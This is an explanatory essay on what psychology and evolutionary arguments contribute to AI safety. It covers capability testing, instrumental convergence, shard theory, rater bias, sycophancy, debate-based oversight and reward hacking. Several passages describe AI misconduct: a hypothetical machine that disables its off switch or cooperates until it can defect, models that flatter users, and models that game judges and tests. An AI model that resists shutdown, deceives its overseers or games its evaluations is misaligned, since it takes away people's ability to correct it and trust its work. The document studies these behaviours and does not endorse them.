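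To test a system, researchers would give it many tasks for each faculty, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show how the system compares with people on each faculty. A system might do better than 95% of people at reasoning but only 30% at learning. Burnell and colleagues would expect that system to struggle with some ordinary work, even if its average were high.

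They ask for unpublished tasks, so that a system can't have seen the answers, and for several formats for each faculty. To support using several formats, they cite research on how the content of a reasoning problem changes people's performance, including experiments with Wason's cards. The lesson for exam designers is that one version of a puzzle can make a reasoner look much better or worse than another.

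Burnell and colleagues deliberately limit the framework to what a system can do, leaving out how it does it. They expect that some human faculties will prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will have others that people lack. An engineer can therefore use the whole framework with any design. This gives psychology a much smaller role than Langley wanted, but a secure one, because it does not depend on machines resembling people inside.

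Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies in part to DeepMind's list of faculties. Ten scores are less arbitrary than one, but someone still has to choose the tasks that make up "attention" and decide how to combine them. The choice of faculties also makes human strengths the standard. DeepMind's researchers present the list as a starting point and say that good tests hardly exist yet for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Psychologists have studied all four for a long time, so they could help AI researchers with this immediately.

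The profile also leaves out what Burnell and colleagues call propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Their examples are willingness to take risks and alignment with human values. A machine could outperform nearly everyone on all ten faculties and still pursue goals its makers never intended.

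## What human evolution says about an AI's goals

AI's builders may have taken little from evolutionary psychology, but people who worry about an AI's goals have argued about evolution for more than twenty years. Some use it to warn against expecting human motives in a machine. Others note that natural selection favoured reproduction yet produced people who use contraception, and argue that training could similarly produce an AI with goals its designers didn't intend. A few hope to copy the brain circuits that make people care about one another. These arguments rest on different facts, so a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

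### Motives that evolved

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that a very clever machine would not necessarily want to be in charge. Stories about rebellious robots usually assume that it would, which he says projects "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which is a competition, so human reasoning comes with a desire to dominate rivals. An engineer who builds a machine to predict epidemics has no reason to give it that desire.

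Tooby made a similar point in the same essay collection, comparing the AI systems of the time to Buddhas, brilliant teachers who want nothing. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, the computer designer Daniel Hillis (2015) disagreed with both men and expected thinking machines to be ambitious and hungry for power, as people are.

Yudkowsky (2006) had already given a more general warning in the draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008. He argued that the only powerful intelligence our ancestors met was other people. They could predict what someone would do by imagining themselves in that person's place, because both had the same kind of brain. People now do this with things that work quite differently, often without noticing.

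He cites an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil (1996). Their participants firmly believed that God can attend to many events at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described him as doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about a supercomputer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They made the same mistake, though to a lesser degree.

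Yudkowsky thought this habit leads to false comfort as easily as to false alarm. Before the late 1960s, many biologists wrongly expected natural selection to have kind results, such as animals breeding less when food was short, because a decent person would have arranged things that way. He therefore refused to say what "AIs" in general would do. In his view, two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, so the outcome depends on which design people build.

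Tooby and Pinker did not account for machines that learn from human writing. A language model has no evolved taste for dominance, but it trains on stories, speeches and emails by people who have one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) noted that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit its owner's motives. A language model might pick up some human motives less directly, by imitating what people write. It could pick up kindness in the same way, so we can't predict from imitation alone whether it would rebel or obey.

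### Reasons to resist shutdown

Pinker's argument removes one reason for a machine to seek control, but there may be others. Bostrom starts from his orthogonality thesis, which Pinker would accept. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine might have the single final goal of counting the grains of sand on one beach.

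Bostrom then adds the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal, so many intelligent systems would probably pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping current goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008 about what he called "basic AI drives".

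Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and it expects to work for 1,000 more days. It estimates a 5% chance that its operators will switch it off tomorrow, and it could disable the switch at the cost of one day's work. It gains by doing so if

pV > c

where p is the chance of shutdown, V is the work it would lose and c is the cost of preventing the shutdown. Here pV is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 days' work, and c is 1 day. The machine disables the switch, and nothing in the calculation resembles fear or ambition.

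By the same formula, the argument fails for short tasks. A program that has ten minutes to book a restaurant table can lose at most ten minutes' work, and 5% of that is 30 seconds. Almost any attempt to disable the switch would take longer. Bostrom therefore assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. For the argument to hold, the machine must also be able to plan, know how to disable the switch and have little to lose if people catch it.

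Even a modest goal can be unsafe. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be perfectly certain that they all meet the specification, so it keeps testing them and acquires more equipment to make itself slightly surer. It continues only as long as it doesn't have to give up something it values more. An engineer could stop it by designing it to count acquiring equipment as a loss, but would have to think of that beforehand.

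Responsible Intelligent Systems' critical blog post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) sums up Omohundro's argument as claiming that such a system's goals will always justify its means. Omohundro's claim is milder, since he defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website Self-Aware Systems, he suggests that a criminal system might agree to add respect for the law to its goals to avoid imprisonment. Elsewhere on the site, he mentions exceptions such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

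Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people fill in a tax return to avoid getting into trouble, not because they have an urge to do it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar distinction. Animals probably evolved curiosity because knowledge often turns out to be useful in ways they could not foresee. A machine could seek information just as actively by estimating its value, without any delight in discovery. Unlike a retired engineer who still does crosswords, the machine would stop once the information was no longer useful.

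This matters for safety because people are used to looking for danger in other people. A colleague who wants power often shows it by boasting or by small acts of defiance. Bostrom's pi machine might cooperate for years because that was the best way to get digits calculated, then turn on people as soon as it expected to get more digits without them. Anyone who relied on instincts about other humans would notice nothing unusual beforehand.

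In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting. He argues that they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control without testing it. The machine must also be highly intelligent, yet stupid enough to flood a town because someone asked it to maintain the water level behind a dam. In his view, balancing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means are part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to include them.

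This reply is hard to reconcile with his own distinction between being smart and wanting something. A machine can balance only the goals it has, so it may fully understand that the speaker wanted nobody to drown and still care only about the water level.

Pinker is more persuasive about testing. Engineers develop technology step by step, and he notes that rates of fatal accidents at home, at work and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since the first half of the twentieth century. But engineers and governments achieved this partly by studying earlier accidents. This method relies on early failures being small and visible, so it does not work for a machine that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

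Tooby warned against motivated machines, but companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so the goals their training gives them matter a great deal.

### Sugar and contraception

Human evolution is the best-known case of a process that favoured one thing and produced minds that want another. Natural selection favours genes that lead to more copies of themselves. Biologists call the measure of this success inclusive genetic fitness, "inclusive" because helping relatives to reproduce counts too. Our ancestors wanted sweet food, status and sex, not fitness itself, and in their environment people who wanted those things left more descendants. That environment has since changed. Sweetness used to mean ripe fruit, but people can now get it from a drink without calories, and contraception lets them have sex without having children.

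Many AI safety researchers think something similar could happen in training. A network's score depends only on its behaviour, so two motives that lead to the same behaviour during training earn the same score, and the developer may get either. For example, a company that trains an assistant on customers' ratings may get one that tries to help customers or one that tries to please them. The two look alike until a customer hopes to hear that a bad business idea is good.

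Human evolution also suggests that a machine could understand what its makers meant, as Pinker claims a clever one would, without pursuing it. Biologists understand why sex evolved, and they still use contraception.

Human brains have changed little over the last 50,000 years, but in that time people have gone from stone tools to spacecraft. In 2022 Soares predicted from this history that an AI's abilities would make a similar leap into new areas, while the methods that had kept it well behaved would stop working. He calls this the sharp left turn.

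### A billion steps to one

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. An animal learns all its life, but nearly everything it learned disappears when it dies. It passes on its genes, which change very little from one generation to the next. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second and a generation lasts 20 years, as Pope assumes, each brain makes more than 1.2 billion adjustments in the time that evolution makes one.

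Culture allowed people to keep some of this learning. Pope calculates that even if each generation passed on only a ten-thousandth of what it learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Human progress therefore took off because people had begun to preserve learning that was previously lost, although their brains had not suddenly become much better.

AI developers do not waste computation on this scale, because they put most of it into training one large network directly. They therefore have no hidden reserve of computation to draw on. Some researchers have tried a design closer to evolution, in which one learning process runs inside another. In one such method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Other researchers then removed nearly all of the inner process and got about the same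 performance.

Pope compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. The company's cars sometimes explode, but the explosions are not evidence about other manufacturers' cars.

Pope's history is probably too simple. Chimpanzees learn from one another how to crack nuts, so culture did not begin with humans, and Pope still has to explain why it accumulated so much faster in our species. A commenter on his essay, yefreitor, points out that human abilities jumped again with farming, long after people had culture, and suspects that this second jump had more to do with general facts about human intelligence, in which case AI might repeat it.

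Pope also concludes that forecasters should stop citing evolution, even as an illustration, because its mechanism does not apply to AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. That objection seems right, but it supports only a small part of Soares's prediction. Human history shows that sudden jumps happen, but forecasters cannot use it to estimate how likely one is in AI.

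Pope thinks AI might still advance very quickly, either because AI systems do AI research or because they improve their own training data. He considers the second riskier, since current models get their values much more from data than from their design. He expects today's alignment methods to survive most such advances. As evidence, he lists eight methods and eleven recent technical improvements, and he doesn't expect any of the improvements to conflict disastrously with any of the methods. But most of the eleven only make training cheaper, more efficient or more stable, so they are weaker evidence about changes in what training rewards, such as the later use of reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. Pope also proposes a useful test, which is to combine a randomly chosen method and improvement and measure whether the method still works.

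### One system or two

Pope has a separate objection to the contraception example that matters more for a machine's goals. Nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment, although people who use the example often describe humans as a system that trained there and now operates in the modern one. Evolution built a brain with certain rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness, and each living person's brain then learns from birth in the modern world. Ancient and modern people are therefore two systems with the same starting design and different training data.

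The brain's rewards also never included fitness itself, so Pope isn't surprised that people don't pursue fitness. By contrast, an AI developer directly trains the network that people will use and can reward the very behaviour they want.

Language models differ from our ancestors in another way that supports Pope's argument. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them care about it. A language model learns a lot about honesty and helpfulness from text before anyone rewards its answers. Training can then strengthen behaviour that already draws on those concepts.

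Human evolution still proves that a process can favour one thing very strongly and yet produce a mind that wants something else. It cannot show how often this happens, because it is a single case with unusual causes. Yudkowsky and Soares used the precedent again in their 2025 book, so the debate over it continues.

Pope thinks human learning within a lifetime is a better comparison than evolution, but this is not entirely reassuring either. Parents who punish lying may raise an honest daughter, or one who lies only when she expects to get away with it, and the two behave alike in front of their parents.

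### Copying the brain's rewards

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks AI engineers can learn from human motives. If evolution made some people kind by giving a learning brain the right rewards, engineers might find out what those rewards are and use them in a machine. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2024, he describes his main project as "reverse-engineering human social instincts".

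Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, centred on the cortex, learns from scratch. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate circuits that reward things such as eating when hungry. In AI terms, the smaller part contains the reward function, the rule that scores how well the learner is doing.

He has to explain how an innate circuit can reward something it cannot detect. Evolution can put a sugar detector on the tongue, but it can't build a detector for "my friend Ann got the job she wanted", because each brain has to learn who Ann is and what a job is, and the genome cannot specify in advance which cells will store that knowledge.

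Byrnes's answer, in rough outline, starts with simple innate detectors for things like faces and voices. When one of them responds, another circuit learns which patterns in the cortex go with the presence of a person, and eventually that circuit responds to the mere thought of a person. If a woman then imagines Ann's delight, she feels a faint echo of it. Her reward circuits now receive two signals, one that she is thinking of a person and another that the feeling is pleasant. Together these produce a reward, so she comes to enjoy Ann's success even though she was born with no idea of Ann.

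This remains a hypothesis about the brain. In Byrnes's account, the response can also reverse, so that a person enjoys the failure of someone she regards as an enemy. An engineer would want to build the compassion without the spite, and nobody knows how hard that would be. Human kindness also developed among people of roughly similar strength, and many people in history became less kind when they gained power over others. A machine with human social instincts and far more power than any human might not be safe.

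By the end of 2024 Byrnes believed he had a plausible account of drives such as compassion and norm-following. He spent 2025 trying to use it to align AI, and reported in that year's *My AGI safety research* that this was much harder and slower than the neuroscience. In late 2025 he described two human drives in more detail. One rewards the thought that other people are happy, and the other rewards the thought that they approve of you. The desire for approval may largely explain why people follow rules when nobody is watching, but it can also make them chase status.

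His experience is some of the most direct evidence about whether closer study of the mind would have made AI safer. He is a capable researcher who studied the relevant part of neuroscience for years with safety in mind, and then found it difficult to turn the results into a method. One researcher's difficulties don't prove that this can't be done, but they count against the idea that AI researchers could have found ready-made safety advice in the psychology literature.

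### Values from biscuits

Shard theory, which Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, gives the genome a smaller part in shaping human values. Suppose a toddler sees a biscuit, reaches for it and eats it. The sweetness triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever her brain was just doing. After many biscuits, the sight of one activates a small set of habits and plans for getting it, which Pope and Turner call a shard. Other experiences create other shards, such as one that activates when a friend is crying. On this theory, a person's values consist of many shards that compete to influence what she does.

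Reward shapes the shards but need not become their goal. A man may know that heroin would give him intense pleasure and still refuse it because he already cares about his children and his work.

Turner argued that the genome cannot directly specify values that depend on learned concepts, such as concern for one's family or a fear of death. It can supply only fairly simple rewards, and people have to learn the values themselves. Byrnes is trying to get around this limitation, so the two views are closer than they first appear. He thinks that the innate circuits are intricate and keep influencing people throughout life, so an engineer needs to know how they work. Shard theorists put more weight on which experiences a learner has, and in what order. If they are right, an engineer might give a machine good values by providing quite crude rewards at the right moments, without needing to study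 the hypothalamus.

### Twins

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in 2022 that shard theory conflicts with research on the heritability of values. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Researchers estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have nearly the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest formula is

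h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

Here h² is heritability, and r is the correlation between twins of each type, which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers. Suppose the correlation for religious belief is 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then 2 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.4. The home the twins shared accounts for the remaining 0.2 of the identical twins' correlation.

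Twin studies find that many adult values, including political ones, are substantially heritable. Genetic influence on political attitudes appears mainly after people leave home. Miller finds this hard to reconcile with shard theory because children with the same parents get many of the same rewards and punishments, so under that theory they should develop similar values.

His evidence is a good argument against any theory that upbringing determines a person's values, but it doesn't show that genes specify values directly. A gene that makes a girl slightly more anxious may lead her to different friends, a different job and eventually different politics, all through learning. Shard theory can allow for this, since genes can affect both the brain's rewards and how it learns.

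Heritability is also limited, like the g factor, to describing differences between people. Practically everyone dislikes pain, so there are few differences for genes to explain, although the dislike is surely innate. The heritability of a value, whether low or high, therefore does not show whether the value is learned or innate.

If people with different genes draw different values from similar experiences, as Miller argues, two networks with different designs might also learn different values from similar training. Pope expects design choices to have little effect on a model's values. AI researchers can test this much more easily than psychologists can, by training two designs with the same data and rewards and comparing how they behave.

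### Which machines

Byrnes is concerned with a kind of AI that nobody has built. In *My AGI safety research*, he attributes human intelligence to one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex. He considers this algorithm more powerful than large language models and expects someone to reverse-engineer or reinvent it eventually. His view of how people think is therefore closer to that of believers in general learning than to Tooby's, but he agrees with evolutionary psychologists that many human motives are innate.

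If general AI does arrive this way, its reward function will matter a great deal, and so will the order in which neuroscientists make their discoveries. If they worked out the learning algorithm before the social instincts, they would help someone build a powerful mind without knowing how to make it care about people.

*My research agenda and work*, another alignment researcher's account of his plans, instead predicts that developers will add continuous learning and executive function to language models, and that these systems are the most likely to become capable of taking control. It acknowledges that Byrnes's kind of machine might still overtake them. A language model that kept learning from rewards after its release would be more like a brain, so Byrnes's research would apply to it more directly.

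Shard theory already applies to language models to some extent, because developers train them with rewards after they have learned from text. But these models have no hypothalamus, and for qualities such as helpfulness and tact, their rewards come largely from people who judge their answers. A model's goals may therefore depend on what those people notice and like.

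## Studies of the people who train and supervise AI

Psychology's most practical relevance to AI safety comes from how developers train language models. They ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of what those people prefer, so the model also learns any mistakes they consistently make.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, asked social scientists to help with AI safety research. They proposed teaching machines human values by asking people a huge number of questions about what is better or worse. They expected many wrong answers, because people are biased, lack specialist knowledge and can't follow very long arguments. They argued that only experiments on people could show how much this mattered, and that few AI safety researchers knew how to run such experiments.

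Programs in 2019 could not argue well enough for such experiments, so Irving and Askell suggested that people take the programs' place. In one informal game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about which it was. The judge could not see the photograph, but each debater could reveal one pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won. Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because a judge could expose a human liar by demanding many details quickly, but a machine might lie fluently at any speed.

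When OpenAI announced the paper, it said it was hiring social scientists for this research. Irving later joined the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists questions inspired by the 2019 paper, such as whether developers should give confident raters more weight, and whether raters ignore an AI assistant's advice or follow it without question. Irving also co-wrote a newer version of the appeal, *AI alignment is a human problem*. In February 2026 UK AISI announced 60 grants from a fund that had reached £27 million, though the money covers every kind of alignment research.

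### From choices to scores

A model may write millions of answers during training, too many for people to read. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick one. The reward model gives each answer a score, s, and a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a probability:

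P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A and B have equal scores, raters should choose A 50% of the time. This rises to about 73% if A scores one point more than B, and to 88% if it scores two points more.

After each choice, the training method raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, with larger changes when the choice was surprising. The scores settle when the predicted probabilities match how often raters choose each answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

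Suppose a rater asks about his own business plan. Answer A praises it, and answer B points out that he forgot to budget for rent. A is worse by 0.5 points, so a rater who cared only about quality would choose it with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 38%. But this rater also likes people to agree with him, which adds 1.0 point to A. The difference is now −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5, and he chooses A about 62% of the time. The reward model learns only from choices, so it gives the flattering answer the higher score.

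Hiring more raters with the same weakness only measures the 62% more precisely. Carelessness does much less harm. If a fifth of unbiased raters chose by tossing a coin, A would win about 40% of comparisons instead of 38%, and B would still come out ahead. The most dangerous errors are therefore the ones most people share, which psychologists have spent decades cataloguing.

### Preferences that move

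The formula also assumes that raters have stable preferences. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When they described one response as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When they told another group that 400 people would die under this response, which is the same outcome, only 22% preferred it. The certain option's Bradley-Terry score is therefore 0.94 points higher than the gamble's under the first wording and 1.27 points lower under the second.

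*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that human raters and AI judges often failed to notice when the experimenter had swapped their choice for the answer they had rejected, a weakness known as choice blindness. The usual measures of a reward model's quality did not reveal the damage from swapped labels. Still, people may choose for good reasons and then forget what they chose, so a missed swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary.

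Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target, even when they are stable and accurately measured. A preference leaves out the values behind it, and using a single score assumes that people can trade off all their values on one scale. The standard theory of rational choice also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes that AI systems instead meet standards that suit their social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

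Asking raters what a good adviser would say, instead of which answer they like, might reduce flattery. A patient with a cold may prefer a doctor who prescribes antibiotics, for example, but a good doctor would refuse. Raters could still misjudge whether an answer met that standard, so it would still be necessary to study them.

### Flattery

AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They looked for its source in records of people choosing between answers, and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

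The bias is probably much smaller than the 1.0 point in the example. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human choices, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The strongest preference for agreement often appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

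If flattery were worth only 0.1 points, the bad answer about the business plan would lose, getting 40% of the choices. But a small bias can still decide between answers of nearly equal quality, and reinforcement learning keeps searching for whatever raises the score. Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing a model's answers for higher scores sometimes made them less truthful and more sycophantic.

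In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

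The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It started withdrawing the update four days after the rollout began.

The users' approval was poor evidence because it came from the same weakness that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI already had warnings about this. Sharma and colleagues had published their results eighteen months earlier, and OpenAI's own staff had discussed the risk, but the company's release process included no test for sycophancy. Social psychologists could also have warned OpenAI, since they have studied how agreement and praise make people likeable since the 1960s. The case supports the claim that ignoring human biases makes AI less safe, but AI researchers had already made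 the neglected finding themselves.

### Two debaters and a judge

Sycophancy is fairly easy to spot once someone looks for it, but supervision is harder when a model knows more than its supervisors. Irving and Askell put most of their hope in debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. An honest debater can point the judge to the flaw in an argument too long for the judge to check alone.

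They realised that debate could also make things worse. A judge willing to correct a prejudice might reach the truth, but one who enjoys having it confirmed would reward whichever debater exploited it. They guessed that debate favours the truth above some threshold of ability and manipulation below it, but they did not know on which side most people fall.

In early experiments at OpenAI, human debaters could win by using ambiguous words or by making arguments so tangled that nobody could find the flaw. Results improved when judges had something definite to check. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser who might be lying. With AI debaters, the figures were 78% and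 80%, which is no real difference. The AI systems of the time argued badly for wrong answers, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose them.

Khan and colleagues used a similar set-up in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). According to a review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), people answered 88% of questions correctly after reading a debate and 60% without one. When Khan and colleagues made the AI systems more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate if two systems argued against each other, but less accurate if they heard only one. This is the most favorable result for debate, because it suggests that a good procedure can use a model's persuasiveness to help judges reach correct answers.

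However, these judges' ignorance was easy to fix, since a passage from the story could settle the question. Someone supervising an advanced AI may have all the evidence and still not understand it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The team arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the subject. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides.

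People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Among those who questioned a single AI adviser instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower. Even 57.6% is poor for a training signal, because a developer who relied on those verdicts would reward the wrong side in about two debates out of five.

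Pooling judgements helped more. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave confident people more weight. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding added nothing. Irving and Askell had asked for results of this kind, and a developer could act on them without any new machine learning.

But such experiments are few, and most are small. Irving complained in an online comment that later studies of supervision had been too small, or too weak in other ways, to detect the problem of tangled arguments. AI companies also seem slow to use these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading company using debate or similar techniques to supervise its models in production.

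### Out-arguing experts

The need for a good procedure grows as machines become more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and people are. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize.

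| Persuaders | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The shifts are relative to people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but the coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

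In a separate experiment with real money, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell them apart, and the number of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether people thought it had made things up.

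Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. This fading is reassuring for democracy but less so for AI training, because a rater records a verdict within minutes and the model learns from it at once.

The experiments did not test supervision directly. The AI had instructions to persuade, and nobody had asked the participants to look for errors. Policy questions also have no agreed correct answers, so participants who changed their minds may have been right to do so. But the participants could not screen out false claims, which a supervisor has to do.

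### Tests and automated graders

An engineer could accept all this and still see no need for psychologists, because ordinary testing can find flaws such as sycophancy, and AI systems can replace tired or gullible raters. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days and said it would add tests for it. Anthropic has test suites for failures such as hallucination, social bias and concealed uncertainty. A fixed rule scores some answers and an AI judge scores others.

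Automated judges can also be at least as accurate as people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates. Ordinary AI judges did about as well, and AI judges given human-like personas did better. Carro and colleagues' results were similar, although debate did not reliably help their AI judges. One of these, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85% to 79% accuracy after the debates, still far above the 58% that people reached. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers had chosen people so that half held false beliefs, but it shows that judges can gain from debate and still be less accurate than a judge that doesn't.

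A model in training can learn to exploit an automated judge, which is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. The judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key.

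Without a word limit, the critic soon won nearly every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues found this weakness through ordinary testing and fixed it by limiting critiques to 150 words, much as Hackenburg's team had removed the AI's advantage over people. This supports the reply. But Kenton's team could see that the judge was going wrong because mathematics problems have known answers. Developers most need judges for questions without known answers, where rising scores would look like success even if the judge was wrong.

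Using several automated judges may not help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a judging program called Jev was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Combining verdicts doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, whether they are machines or people. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) advises against letting any automated judge alone decide something important.

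Some of these biases may come from people, since AI judges learn from human writing and often from human ratings. A developer who replaces raters with machines may therefore keep the raters' mistakes and lose the chance to ask the raters to explain them. Supervision also gets harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four supervision games in which the supervisors' success rate fell in every game as the other side got stronger.

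The engineer's reply works best for flaws that someone has already named and for tasks with known answers. For other flaws and tasks, developers need to learn which errors judges share, whether the judges are human or artificial. Psychologists test for such errors by changing one feature, such as the wording of a question or the length of an answer, and checking whether the verdict changes when it shouldn't.

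### An evolved talent for argument

Nearly all of this research uses cognitive psychology (on topics such as framing and memory) or social psychology (on flattery, persuasion and group decisions). None of the experiments depends on an explanation of why people have these biases.

In 2011 Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that human reasoning evolved for argument, because people need to persuade others and avoid being misled. If so, people should be biased when they defend their own views but fairly good at judging someone else's. This might explain why groups who discuss Wason's card puzzle do much better than people who attempt it alone, and it is a reason to expect debate to help human judges.

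Carro's participants gained from watching a debate, as Mercier and Sperber would predict, but not from discussing it. One person can demonstrate the solution to Wason's puzzle to the rest of a group, which is usually not possible with a claim about mirror life. Any evolved talent for judging arguments also developed among people who spoke at human speed and knew roughly as much as their listeners, so it may be a poor defence against an opponent that produces 300 words in under a second.

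## What failures in trained systems show

Trained AI systems have now failed in enough well-documented ways to test whether neglecting psychology made AI less safe. If it did, psychologists' knowledge should have predicted some of these failures better than other theories did, or it should help engineers fix them.

### Scoring well without doing the task

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon without ever finishing the race, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players. This is a form of reward hacking in which a program exploits the scoring rules rather than a judge. A language model asked to write a program that passes certain tests may likewise write one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers.

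Goodhart's law explains this without a theory of the mind. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments rely on them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

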